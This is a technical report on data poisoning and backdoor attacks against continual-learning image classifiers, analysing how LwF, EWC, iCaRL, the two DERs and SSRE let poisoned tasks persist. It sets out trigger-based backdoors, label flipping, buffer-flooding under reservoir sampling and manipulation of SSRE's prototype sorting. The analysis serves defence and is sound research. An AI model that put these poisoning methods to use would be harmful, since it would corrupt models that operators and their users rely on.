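# Data poisoning in continual learning: how stored examples change a learner's vulnerability

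## Continual learning, data poisoning and what an attacker can reach

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a sequence of tasks without retraining on all the data from earlier ones. Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the resulting model fails in a way an attacker wants. A continual learner keeps taking in new training data, and each new batch gives an attacker another chance to poison it. What the poison can damage depends partly on how the learner protects what it learned from earlier tasks. Some learners store a few old training examples and keep training on them, while others store none and instead limit how much the model can change.

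### Learning tasks in sequence

Most neural networks learn from one fixed dataset, which the training program shuffles and goes through many times. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), when new data arrive, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, despite the cost. Training on the new data alone would be far cheaper, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, the rapid and drastic loss of earlier skills. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on the current data. That error doesn't measure performance on the old tasks, so the weights drift away from the values that worked for those tasks.

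In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data erased much of what simple networks had learned. The same network can learn both tasks if it sees their data mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, gives a concrete case. It has 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, split it into six tasks: 50 classes first, then five tasks of 10 classes each. The learner therefore receives 25,000 training images at the start and five later deliveries of 5,000. After the sixth task it should still recognise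 the first 50 classes, although their images left the training stream five tasks ago. (A task here is one batch of the sequence. Some papers call it an iteration, an experience or a context.)

Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge. Increasing one usually reduces the other. A network with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while a network with no protection against forgetting learns the new task and loses the old ones. This trade-off also affects security. Poison acts through the weight changes it causes, so, as Pawlak and colleagues point out, a model that never updates is immune to it. A continual learner has to update to learn new tasks, so it cannot be immune in this way.

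How hard the learner's job is depends on what it must work out at test time. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish these settings:

- In task-incremental learning, the model knows which task a test image comes from. For an image from the fourth CIFAR-100 task, it only has to choose among ten classes.
- In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the conditions change, as when a driving system meets new weather. CIFAR-100 cut up by class does not fit this setting naturally.
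- In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model must choose among all the classes so far with no hint about the task. At the end of the six-task sequence that means 100 candidates for every image.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100, which use a different split, with ten tasks of ten classes each, show how much the hint helps. In the task-incremental setting, a network trained on the tasks in sequence without protection reached 61.4% accuracy, against 78.8% for one trained on all the data together. In the class-incremental setting, the figures were 7.7% and 49.8%. A network that classified the last ten classes perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 10%, so 7.7% means near-total loss of the earlier tasks. Part of the difficulty is that the learner must distinguish classes it never saw together.

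Much of the older work on attacks used the easier, task-incremental setting. Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier poisoning studies. All six tested task-incremental learners and none tested class-incremental learners, so their results may not carry over to the class-incremental setting.

### Keeping examples, or keeping none

An exemplar is a training example from an earlier task that the learner stores and reuses. The buffer is the fixed-size memory that holds the exemplars. Replay means mixing old examples into the training on a new task, usually by adding up two errors:

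total loss = loss on the current task + loss on the replayed examples

Some systems replay imitations of the old data produced by a generative model, instead of stored examples from a buffer. In the ten-task experiment above, plain replay with 100 stored images per class raised class-incremental accuracy from 7.7% to 37.6%.

An operator can store a fixed number of exemplars per class, which makes the memory grow with every task, or fix the total and shrink each class's share as new classes arrive. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), a survey, describes both policies. With a total of 2,000 images, the six-task learner could hold 40 per class after the first task and 20 per class after the last, or 4% of the original training images. It might pick images at random or choose those whose features are close to their class average. The selection rule determines which poisoned images, if any, are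 stored.

An exemplar-free method stores no training examples from earlier tasks, but it may store other things, such as a copy of the previous model or a prototype for each class. A prototype summarizes a class in feature space (the network's internal description of its inputs), typically as the mean of the class's features. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) gives this definition.

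Privacy is the most common reason for giving up exemplars. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), another survey, links the interest in exemplar-free methods to tightening legislation, and *Exemplar-free Online Continual Learning* (2022) gives the example of medical data that an institution may not keep for long. Operators can face a similar problem when several suppliers each let them train on images but not keep them. The other common reason is memory. According to *Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning via Incremental Representation* (2024), twenty exemplars per class for CIFAR-100 take up 5.85 megabytes, while the network itself takes up 1.76. A few megabytes matter only on very small devices, so for most operators, restrictions on keeping the data are probably the more serious obstacle.

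Experiments on exemplar-free methods usually start with a large first task, as the six-task split does, so that the network learns good features before the small tasks begin. The operator also tends to have the most control over that first task, so an outsider is more likely to reach the data for one of the later, small tasks.

### Kinds of poisoning

Suppose an attacker can alter the fourth task, whose ten classes include wolves. The attacker might blur every image to make the model worse in general. This is an availability attack, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker might instead choose a targeted attack, which damages a chosen task, class or input and spares the rest, for example by making the model mistake certain wolves for foxes.

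A backdoor is a targeted attack that takes effect only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, the attacker might add a white square to one corner of some training images and label them all "bus". The model learns to connect the square with buses. It still classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but labels any later photograph with the square as a bus. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker must also be able to put the trigger into the model's inputs after training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that no other type of attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data.

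General surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) class both targeted attacks and backdoors as integrity attacks. In continual learning, the line between integrity and availability is less clear, because an attack may target one task and ruin the learner's performance on all of it. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) target one task in this way but class the result as a loss of availability.

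Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. In label-changing poison, also called dirty-label poison, the attacker gives examples wrong labels; the simplest version flips labels and leaves the images unchanged. Clean-label poison alters the images but leaves their labels correct, which suits an attacker who cannot control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. Cinà and colleagues reserve the term "clean-label" for changes too slight to notice, whereas Pawlak and colleagues also apply it to visibly blurred pictures, because a blurred picture of a wolf is still labelled "wolf".

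### The attacker's powers

The attackers in the literature differ in how many tasks they can poison, what share of a task they can poison, whether they see the model, and whether they know anything about the other tasks.

Studies assume that an attacker can poison anywhere from one task to all of them. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the sequence (such as one task in every ten), and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number however long the sequence is (such as three tasks in total). *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) assumes a backdoor in a small part of every task.

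The share of data an attacker poisons depends on which total it is measured against. Cinà and colleagues grade poisoning as small up to 10% of the training set and medium up to 30%. If an attacker corrupts all 5,000 images of the fourth CIFAR-100 task, that is 10% of the full training set, which is still small on their scale, but 100% of the new data the learner gets during that task. Hu and Duan instead measure strength by the expected squared size of the changes to a task's data, which must stay within a budget. They also distinguish changes that average out to zero, like noise, from changes that push the data in a consistent direction.

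A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model in full, and can calculate which small change to an image will do the most harm. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without full knowledge can sometimes train a substitute model, design the poison against it and hope the poison also works on the real model. White-box experiments help find the worst case, though few real suppliers of data would know this much.

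Ordinary training uses only one dataset, so the question of what an attacker knows about other tasks hardly arises. In continual learning, an attacker who knows an earlier task can try to make the model forget it. Kluss and Bunzel argue that an attacker can also target a future task, because it is often possible to infer from a model's purpose what it will learn next, and someone may already have collected the data.

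| Attacker | Tasks poisoned | Share of a poisoned task | Sees the model | Knows other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues | One | Up to all of it | No | No |
| Kluss and Bunzel, swapped labels or images | One | All of it | No | A label or the images of a later task |
| Kluss and Bunzel, calculated image changes | One | Under half on average | Yes, or a close copy | At least one label, sometimes the images |
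| Hu and Duan | A few, or a steady fraction | No cap on the share; a budget for the size of the changes | Yes | No access to earlier datasets |

Damage from the attacker in the first row is the most worrying in practice, because that attacker needs so little access. But the same limited access makes the attacker easier to stop, so success against this attacker alone is weak evidence that a defence is strong.

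### Why a sequence helps an attacker

Most standard defences assume that poison makes up a small fraction of the data. This is reasonable in ordinary training, where a single supplier rarely provides most of a large dataset. But a continual learner may get all the data for a task from one source. Pawlak and colleagues base their argument on this situation, in which an operator trains on data from several providers and one of them is hostile. A filter that looks for odd images among normal ones can't easily detect the poison when every image from that provider has the same blur.

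The operator may also be unable to detect the damage. According to NIST, routine accuracy checks usually reveal availability attacks, but checking old classes requires old data, and an exemplar-free operator has data only for the current task. Even the check on the current task is weak, because the operator normally holds back part of the same delivery for validation, and if the delivery is poisoned, so is the validation set. The operator also doesn't know in advance what accuracy to expect on an unfamiliar task. Exemplars help somewhat because the operator can use them to test the old classes, but the learner has trained on them, so its accuracy on them will be higher than on new images.

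Training on tasks in sequence also helps the attacker. Each task starts from the weights left by the last, so an attacker with repeated access can push the model a little further each time, a danger Hu and Duan describe as specific to continual learning. An operator who discovers the poisoning late cannot retrain without the poisoned delivery if the clean ones are no longer available. However, an attacker who supplies data may not know when in the sequence the operator will use it.

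### Measuring the damage

Researchers compare a poisoned run with a clean run over the same tasks. They report accuracy separately for the poisoned task, the earlier tasks and the later tasks. If the poison is in task 4 of the six-task sequence, tasks 1 to 3 are the earlier tasks and tasks 5 and 6 are the later ones. Accuracy is measured on clean test images that the operator would not have. Researchers may measure it right after the poisoned task, at the end of the sequence, or both. Comparing the two measurements shows whether the damage lasts.

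Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on a task between the moment the model has just learned it and some later point. Write *a*(*i*, *j*) for the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*. Forgetting of task *j* by the end of a sequence of *T* tasks is then

*F*(*j*) = *a*(*j*, *j*) − *a*(*T*, *j*)

A model that scores 80% on task 2 after learning it and 50% after task 6 has forgotten 30 percentage points. A negative value means that the model improved. The first term, *a*(*j*, *j*), measures plasticity and is worth checking before the difference, because if poison stops the model from learning a task at all, the model has nothing to forget and *F* is close to zero.

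Averages over all tasks can mislead in a similar way. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two models that both average 50%, although one scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and the other does the reverse. The usual average also counts every task equally, so in the six-task split the first 50 classes get only a sixth of the weight.

For backdoors and other attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, the main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. Studies need to report it with the accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the attacker wants the label "bus", a model that labels every image "bus" has a success rate of 100%, but any operator would notice that it gets ordinary images wrong.

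## What LwF, EWC, iCaRL, DER and SSRE keep from earlier tasks

LwF, EWC, iCaRL, SSRE and the two methods called DER all train on the new task's images and labels, so corrupted data can reach any of them. They differ in what they carry over from earlier tasks. That material protects the old classes, but it can also preserve the effect of poison after the poisoned task ends.

A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor is the stack of layers that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The classifier, usually a single layer, turns the features into one score per class. In the formulas below, L_new is the ordinary classification loss on the new task. It is high when the network gives a low probability to the label that came with an image.

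### LwF: the previous model's outputs

Learning without Forgetting, or LwF, stores no old images and no class summaries. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, replaced the missing old data with the old network's outputs on the new images. Take the fourth task of the six-task CIFAR-100 split, which adds ten classes to the 70 already learned:

1. The program passes every new image through the network as it stood after task 3, and records the probabilities for the 70 old classes. None of the images shows an old class, but the probabilities still carry information. A wolf might come out as 60% fox and 25% bear.
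2. It adds ten outputs with random weights to the classifier.
3. It trains the new outputs alone, with all other weights frozen, and then trains the whole network.

The loss in the last stage is

L = L_new + λ · L_old + R

R is a standard penalty on large weights, and λ sets how much the old tasks count. Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most of their experiments, while Pawlak and colleagues used 10 in their poisoning tests. L_old compares the recorded probability *p* of each old class with the current probability *q*:

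L_old = − Σ *p* log *q* (summed over the old classes)

The program softens both sets of probabilities by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling each set to add up to one, so that 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%. This gives more weight to the small probabilities, which carry information about how similar the classes are. Distillation is training one network to reproduce another's outputs or features. Li and Hoiem found that other reasonable measures of the difference between the two sets worked almost as well.

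LwF originally gave each task its own output layer, and the user chose the layer at test time. The first experiments covered only two tasks, according to *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021), but the method extends to longer sequences by distilling the outputs for every earlier task. In class-incremental learning, the model instead picks the class with the highest score across all the outputs.

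Li and Hoiem warned that the new images may be a poor sample of the old task's images. An attacker who supplies the new images controls that sample. If every image in task 4 is blurred, LwF trains the new network to agree with the old one on blurred images, and no term in the loss measures whether they agree on sharp images from earlier tasks. Flipped labels leave L_old's targets correct, because the old network's recorded probabilities depend only on the images. They corrupt only L_new, but L_new still changes the shared weights.

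When task 5 starts, LwF records probabilities from the network as it stood at the end of task 4. Training then favors preserving any damage from task 4, and the operator has no older network to compare against unless they saved a copy.

### EWC: old weights and how much each one matters

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, also stores no images. It limits forgetting by limiting how far the important weights can move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared the limit to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that mattered more to the old task. The loss is

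L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, vᵢ is its value at the end of the old task and Fᵢ is its importance. Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 and another has 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 1.25λ to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0125λ. Training will therefore mostly change the second.

EWC bases each weight's importance on the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weight affects the network's output probabilities. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) explains that EWC computes this on the old task's data, which it must do before the data become unavailable. The usual calculation squares the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight and averages the result over the examples.

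Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. If A is the old task's data and B the new task's, then

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The term log p(B | w) is the negative of the new task's loss. All the information from the old data about the weights is in p(w | A), which is too complicated to compute exactly for a neural network. EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for important weights and wide for the others. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty above.

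EWC's weighting makes a large difference. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed pattern for each task. When they protected every weight equally, the network forgot less but could not learn the next task properly. With EWC, it learned the new task and could still do the old one.

When a third task arrives, EWC can keep a separate penalty for each earlier task or merge the penalties into one, since the sum of two quadratics is also quadratic. The version in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) adds each task's importances to a running total and stores only the latest weights, so it keeps two numbers per weight regardless of the number of tasks. One variant averages the importances and caps them at 0.001, which allows a larger λ.

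EWC classifies with the network's ordinary output, and in class-incremental learning it protects old classes rather poorly. In Pawlak and colleagues' unpoisoned six-task runs, EWC ended at 33.9% accuracy over all tasks, compared with 48.8% for LwF and 68.1% for a network trained on all the data together. A small drop for EWC under attack may therefore mean only that it had less accuracy to lose.

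An attacker who corrupts task 4 cannot change the importances that EWC has already computed for tasks 1 to 3, but can still move the weights that those tasks hardly used. At the end of task 4, EWC computes importances on the poisoned data and adds them to the total. It then puts a larger penalty on changing the weights that fit the poison, which partly protects the poison's effect during tasks 5 and 6. This happens because the formula treats all past data as equally sound. A cap on the importances might help by limiting how much any one task can add to the penalty on a weight, though it was not designed as a defence.

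### iCaRL: exemplars, distillation and class means

iCaRL, short for incremental classifier and representation learning, keeps a fixed number *K* of old images. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, used those images in training, in distillation and in classification.

When a new task arrives, the program combines its images with the exemplars, runs the current network on all of them and records the outputs for the old classes. It then trains on the combined set with the loss

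L = Σ (over images) [ Σ (over new classes) H(*t*, *g*) + Σ (over old classes) H(*r*, *g*) ]

where *g* is the network's current output for a class, between 0 and 1. For a new class the target *t* is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. For an old class the target *r* is the recorded output. H is the usual loss for a yes-or-no question, H(*t*, *g*) = −*t* log *g* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *g*).

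Once an exemplar's class is old, iCaRL takes the targets for the old classes from recorded outputs and uses the exemplar's label only to indicate that the image belongs to none of the new classes. A false label from task 4 therefore does direct damage only during task 4. In later tasks, it acts through the outputs the network has already learned and through the class means described below.

After training, the program chooses exemplars for the new classes by herding. Herding is a procedure that picks images one at a time so that the average features of the chosen images stay as close as possible to the average for the whole class. If μ is the class average and φ(x) the features of image x, the *k*th pick is the image that minimises

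‖ μ − (1/*k*) [ φ(x) + the sum of the features already picked ] ‖

An example with one feature shows how herding differs from picking the most typical images. Suppose four images have the values 1, 2, 4 and 9, which average 4. Herding picks 4 first. It picks 2 next, because that brings the average of the picks to 3, closer to the overall average than adding 1 or 9 would. It then picks 9, the least typical image, because that brings the average to 5, while 1 would bring it to about 2.3. An unusual image can therefore enter the memory if it balances the earlier picks, so a filter that expects exemplars to be typical would wrongly flag some clean ones.

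iCaRL lists each class's exemplars in the order herding picked them, and deletes from the end of the list when new classes shrink each class's equal share of the memory. With *K* = 2,000, a class from task 4 starts with 25 exemplars and finishes task 6 with the first 20. A poisoned image therefore stays in memory longer the earlier herding picked it.

iCaRL averages the features of each class's exemplars and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Rebuffi and colleagues chose this rule instead of using the network's output scores because the classifier's weights for old classes stop fitting when the feature extractor changes. Since iCaRL stores images rather than features, it can recompute the averages with the latest extractor.

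Poison in the memory can therefore affect the learner in several ways. If corruption moves the features of one exemplar out of 20, the class average moves a twentieth as far (ignoring a rescaling step in iCaRL), and the same image also enters every later round of training. If the attacker supplied all the images for a class, herding has no clean images to choose from, so it picks the exemplars that best represent the poisoned class. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* found significant weaknesses in a range of exemplar-based learners, even when the attacker used an unrelated dataset.

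### Two methods called DER

Dark Experience Replay (Buzzega and colleagues, 2020) and Dynamically Expandable Representation (Yan, Xie and He, 2021) are both abbreviated DER, and both store old images, so a results table that lists only "DER" is easy to misread. From here on, *dark DER* means the first method and *expandable DER* means the second.

This report uses the name DER without a qualifier for Kluss and Bunzel's results because it is uncertain which DER they ran. They cite and describe expandable DER, but they ran their experiments with Avalanche, a library of ready-made continual learning methods, and the code may have run dark DER instead. A result for one method is weak evidence about the other. If the code ran dark DER, their results don't test whether frozen extractors resist poison.

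### Expandable DER: frozen extractors and a growing network

Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, avoided overwriting old features by giving each task its own feature extractor. At the start of task 4, the program freezes the extractors from tasks 1 to 3 and adds a fourth, which begins as a copy of the third. Each image passes through all four, and the program joins their features into one long list for the classifier. Training uses the new images together with stored exemplars, and it minimises

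L = L_class + λₐ · L_aux + λₛ · L_size

L_class is the ordinary classification loss over all old and new classes, computed on the new images and the exemplars. L_aux comes from a second, temporary classifier that takes only the new extractor's features as input. This classifier has one output for each new class and one for all the old classes combined, which pushes the new extractor to learn features that separate new classes from old ones. L_size penalizes network size. During training, the program learns which channels of the new extractor it can remove, then removes them afterwards. Without this pruning, the network would grow by a full extractor per task.

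The program then discards the classifier's weights and trains a new classifier on a subset with equal numbers of images from every class. This corrects for the imbalance in the training data, which has far more images of the new classes than exemplars of the old ones. To classify an image, the model picks the class with the highest score.

The frozen extractors give strong protection because data from task 4 cannot change their features. But the classifier combines these with the new extractor's features, so poisoned features can still raise the wrong class's score for a photograph of a fox. The balanced subset should help the classifier give less weight to misleading features, because its old exemplars are clean if the attacker poisoned only task 4.

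Freezing also has a drawback that doesn't show up in experiments on clean data. If the operator trains the fourth extractor on poisoned images, the method freezes the poisoned weights. Training on later tasks cannot repair them and can only make the classifier rely less on that extractor. The fifth extractor also starts as a copy of the fourth, so it begins with the poisoned weights. However, an operator who discovers the attack knows which extractor to remove, whereas isolating the damage is much harder when all the tasks share the same weights. Removing the fourth extractor would not clean the fifth or the exemplars from task 4.

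### Dark DER: old images with their old scores

Dark DER uses one network of fixed size. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stored each old image with the scores that the network gave it when the image entered the buffer. These are the raw scores, or logits, before the network turns them into probabilities. The loss is

L = L_new + α · average of ‖ z − h(x) ‖²

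where x is an image from the buffer, z its stored scores and h(x) the network's current scores for it. In other words, dark DER applies distillation to real old images. LwF applies it to new images, because it has nothing else. A variant called DER++ also stores the label and adds an ordinary classification loss on the buffer:

L = L_new + α · average of ‖ z − h(x) ‖² + β · average classification loss on stored images and labels

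Setting both α and β to 0.5 gave stable results. In either version the model classifies with its ordinary output scores.

The buffer is filled by reservoir sampling, which gives every image in the stream the same chance of being in memory and requires neither the stream's length nor the task boundaries. With a buffer of 2,000 images, the 10,000th image has a 20% chance of replacing a randomly chosen stored image.

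Unlike iCaRL's equal shares, reservoir sampling lets an attacker take up more of the buffer by sending more images. Suppose an attacker supplies the 5,000 images of task 4, and the program goes through every task the same number of times. The poisoned task then gets about a tenth of either buffer, or 200 places out of 2,000. If the attacker instead sends 10,000 images for the same ten classes, the poisoned images make up 18% of the stream, and the expected number in the reservoir buffer rises to about 364. In iCaRL it remains 200, since each class has a fixed share. An operator who uses reservoir sampling should therefore limit how many images each supplier can send.

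In dark DER, an image from task 2 keeps the scores it had during task 2, so an attack on task 4 cannot alter those scores. In LwF and iCaRL, the network at the end of the previous task provides all the targets, so a poisoned task changes all of them at once. Dark DER loses this advantage for images it stores during and after the attack. A clean image from task 5 enters the buffer with scores from a network that may still be damaged, and dark DER then trains later versions of the network to reproduce those scores.

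Buzzega and colleagues noted that even in ordinary training, a sudden change in the data may leave the network's scores strongly biased towards earlier tasks, and the buffer may store those biased scores. They added labels in DER++ to counter this bias, and correct labels should also help against corrupted scores. Against flipped labels, DER++ looks more exposed than plain DER because it stores the false label and trains on it at every replay. Plain DER uses the false label only while the task is current, although the label may already have influenced the stored scores.

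In their experiments on clean data, both versions did much better than methods that limit changes to the weights, including a version of EWC. They suggest that estimates of each weight's importance from early tasks become unreliable as the weights change. However, replay also lets an insider attack the learner by choosing which stored images the program replays, without changing any image or label. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) did this to DER++ and other replay learners in *Amnesia*.

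### SSRE: prototypes and temporary side branches

*Self-Sustaining Representation Expansion for Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSRE, a method for operators who are not allowed to keep images. It stores one prototype per class and also needs the previous feature extractor while learning a new task.

Zhu and colleagues designed SSRE to address a weakness in exemplar-free distillation. When only new images are available, distillation mainly preserves the features those images activate. Features that mattered for old classes but not for new ones fade, and the errors build up over the sequence because each network learns from the one before it. To limit this, SSRE restricts which weights can change and which images are used for distillation.

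At the start of a task, the program freezes the existing extractor, called the main branch, and attaches a small trainable side branch to each of its convolution blocks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Each side branch receives the same input as its block, and the program adds their outputs. Only the side branches and the classifier learn from the new task.

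After training, the program merges each side branch into the main one. Weighted sums allow this without any loss, because for main weights M and side weights S

M·x + S·x = (M + S)·x

If the main kernel is 3×3 and the side kernel is 1×1, SSRE pads the side kernel with zeros to make it 3×3 and adds it to the main kernel. It then deletes the side branch, so the network starts the next task at the same size as before, unlike expandable DER, which keeps the parts it adds.

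SSRE freezes the feature extractor only while a task is in progress, although *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) lists it among methods that freeze the extractor. At the end of every task, SSRE merges its side kernels into the main weights, so a poisoned task can permanently alter features that the old classes use. The side kernels' small size limits the change, since adding a 1×1 kernel to a 3×3 one alters only the centre weight of the nine. Zhu and colleagues chose small kernels for accuracy, because 1×1 side branches scored about one to two points higher than 3×3 ones on CIFAR-100.

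The prototypes have two uses. The program first compares each new image's features with every old prototype using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold for any prototype, the program uses the image for distillation, where the loss L_feat measures the distance between the image's current features and those from the previous extractor. It uses the other images in the ordinary classification loss for the new classes. For example, an image of a wolf that closely resembles the fox prototype would help preserve old features, while a less fox-like image would help teach the class "wolf".

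The prototypes also stand in for old images when the classifier trains. The program repeats them until they fill a batch and trains the classifier to give each one its class label, with a loss L_proto. The total is

L = L_new (dissimilar images) + λ · L_feat (similar images) + γ · L_proto

with λ and γ both set to 10. At test time the model uses the classifier's highest score. SSRE does not compare a photograph with the prototypes directly, as iCaRL does with its class averages.

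A poisoned task can produce a false prototype. If all the wolf images were blurred, the stored prototype describes blurred wolves, and every later task trains the classifier on it. The operator cannot recompute the prototype without the images. Clean prototypes can also become inaccurate. Honda explains that once the extractor changes, an old prototype no longer matches the features the new extractor produces for its class. Some other exemplar-free methods correct their prototypes for this, but SSRE relies on distillation to keep the features steady, so it depends on images that an attacker may have supplied.

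An attacker could also exploit the sorting step by altering images to resemble old prototypes, which would send them to distillation, where they would contribute nothing to learning their own class. If the altered images instead looked unlike every prototype, they would skip distillation and leave the old features less protected. The attacker would need the model or a close substitute to do either reliably, though an ordinary blur could shift the sorting by accident.

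An operator worried about this could switch the sorting off with little loss of accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, removing it lowered average accuracy from 65.9% to 65.1% with five added tasks, and from 61.6% to 60.6% with twenty. The baseline scored 61.1% and 51.0%, and the side branches and distillation together accounted for most of the gain over it.

No published experiment appears to measure how poisoning affects SSRE. Pawlak and colleagues tested three exemplar-free methods (LwF, EWC and LwM) and two learners that used a buffer. Kluss and Bunzel tested iCaRL, DER and a replay method called ER-ACE. Sharshar and colleagues tested only replay learners. They describe attacks on prototype selection as related but did not test them. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) covers nine learners but not SSRE, and its attacks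 alter test images rather than training data.

A result for SSRE may exist in a broader backdoor study, such as *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) or *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*. Until one is found, any claim about how SSRE behaves under poisoning is inferred from its design. The measurements on LwF are the closest substitute, but a weak one, because LwF has no prototypes and trains all its weights on every task.

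### Where poison can enter and stay

The table leaves out direct training on the new task's corrupted data, the route all six methods share. "Deduced" marks an entry that follows from the method's design but that no experiment described above tests separately.

| Method | Stored images | Stored summaries | Parts frozen during a new task | Where else poison can enter or stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
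| LwF | None | None; uses the previous network | The previous network, as a reference | New images used for distillation (deduced); the damaged network as the next reference (deduced) |
| EWC | None | An old value and an importance for each weight | None; a penalty restrains important weights | Importances and old values saved after a poisoned task (deduced) |
| iCaRL | Exemplars chosen by herding, equal share per class | None; recomputes class averages from exemplars | The previous network's recorded outputs | Exemplars (attacked in exemplar-based learners generally); class averages (deduced) |
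| Expandable DER | Exemplars | None | All earlier extractors | Exemplars (deduced); a poisoned extractor that the method then freezes (deduced) |
| Dark DER | Random sample of the whole stream | Old scores for each image; labels too in DER++ | None | Choice of images to replay (measured on DER++); stored images, scores and labels (deduced) |
| SSRE | None | One prototype per class | The main branch, until the merge | Prototypes (deduced); sorting of new images (deduced); merged weights (deduced) |

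## How a poisoned task changes the model, with and without stored examples

After an attack on one task, clean training on later tasks can undo some of the damage. How much it undoes depends on what the learner uses in place of its old data. Penalty methods such as EWC use the previous weights. For a model with a single weight *w*, the loss is

L_new(*w*) + (λ/2)(*w* − *v*)²

where *v* is the value of *w* at the end of the previous task. Replay uses stored examples instead. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

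L_new(*w*) + λ · (average loss on the stored examples)

Only the first formula includes the previous weight, *v*. If the attacker poisoned the previous task, *v* reflects the poisoning, and the penalty makes it harder for clean data to move the weight back. An operator therefore has to trust the previous model when using a penalty and the stored examples when using replay.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the supervised fine-tuning of language models, where the data distribution determines the best attainable model. It finds that replay prevents severe forgetting only if old samples are added to the training data itself. By the same reasoning, a poisoned example in memory is part of the training data, so it shifts the best attainable model for as long as it stays there.

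### A model with one weight

Suppose each task has the loss ½(*w* − *b*)², where *w* is the model's weight and *b* is the value of *w* that fits the task best. Clean tasks have *b* = 0. The attacker poisons task 3 so that its *b* is 10, and tasks 4 to 8 are clean. The weight is 0 when task 3 begins.

With a penalty, setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

*w* = (*b* + λ*v*) / (1 + λ)

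Hu and Duan use the same recursion, in different notation, to prove limits on defence when an attacker poisons many tasks. If λ is always 1, the new weight lies halfway between the old weight and the new task's optimum. Task 3 moves the weight to 5, task 4 moves it to 2.5, and so on.

The running-total form of EWC adds each task's importances to the earlier ones, so its penalty grows. In the example, this is the same as setting λ to the number of earlier tasks. The weight is then the plain average of every *b* so far, which is 10/3 after task 3 and 10/4 after task 4.

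For replay, let λ be 1 and let all earlier tasks have equal shares of the memory. The weight is then half the current task's *b* plus half the average *b* of the earlier tasks. During task 4, a third of the memory is poisoned, so the average *b* in memory is 3.33 and the weight is 1.67. If the operator keeps the poisoned examples out of the memory, the weight returns to 0 at task 4.

| Weight after task | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
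|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Accumulating penalty | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| Replay, poison in memory | 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Replay, poison kept out of memory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

During the attack, the fixed penalty and replay do equally well, because the old weight and the old data both pull the model's weight towards 0. They differ from task 4 onwards. Replay with a poisoned memory recovers faster at first, but the fixed penalty matches it at task 5 and does better after that. The weight falls below 0.1 at task 9 with the fixed penalty, at task 52 with replay from a poisoned memory, and at task 101 with the accumulating penalty.

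### Fast recovery and its cost

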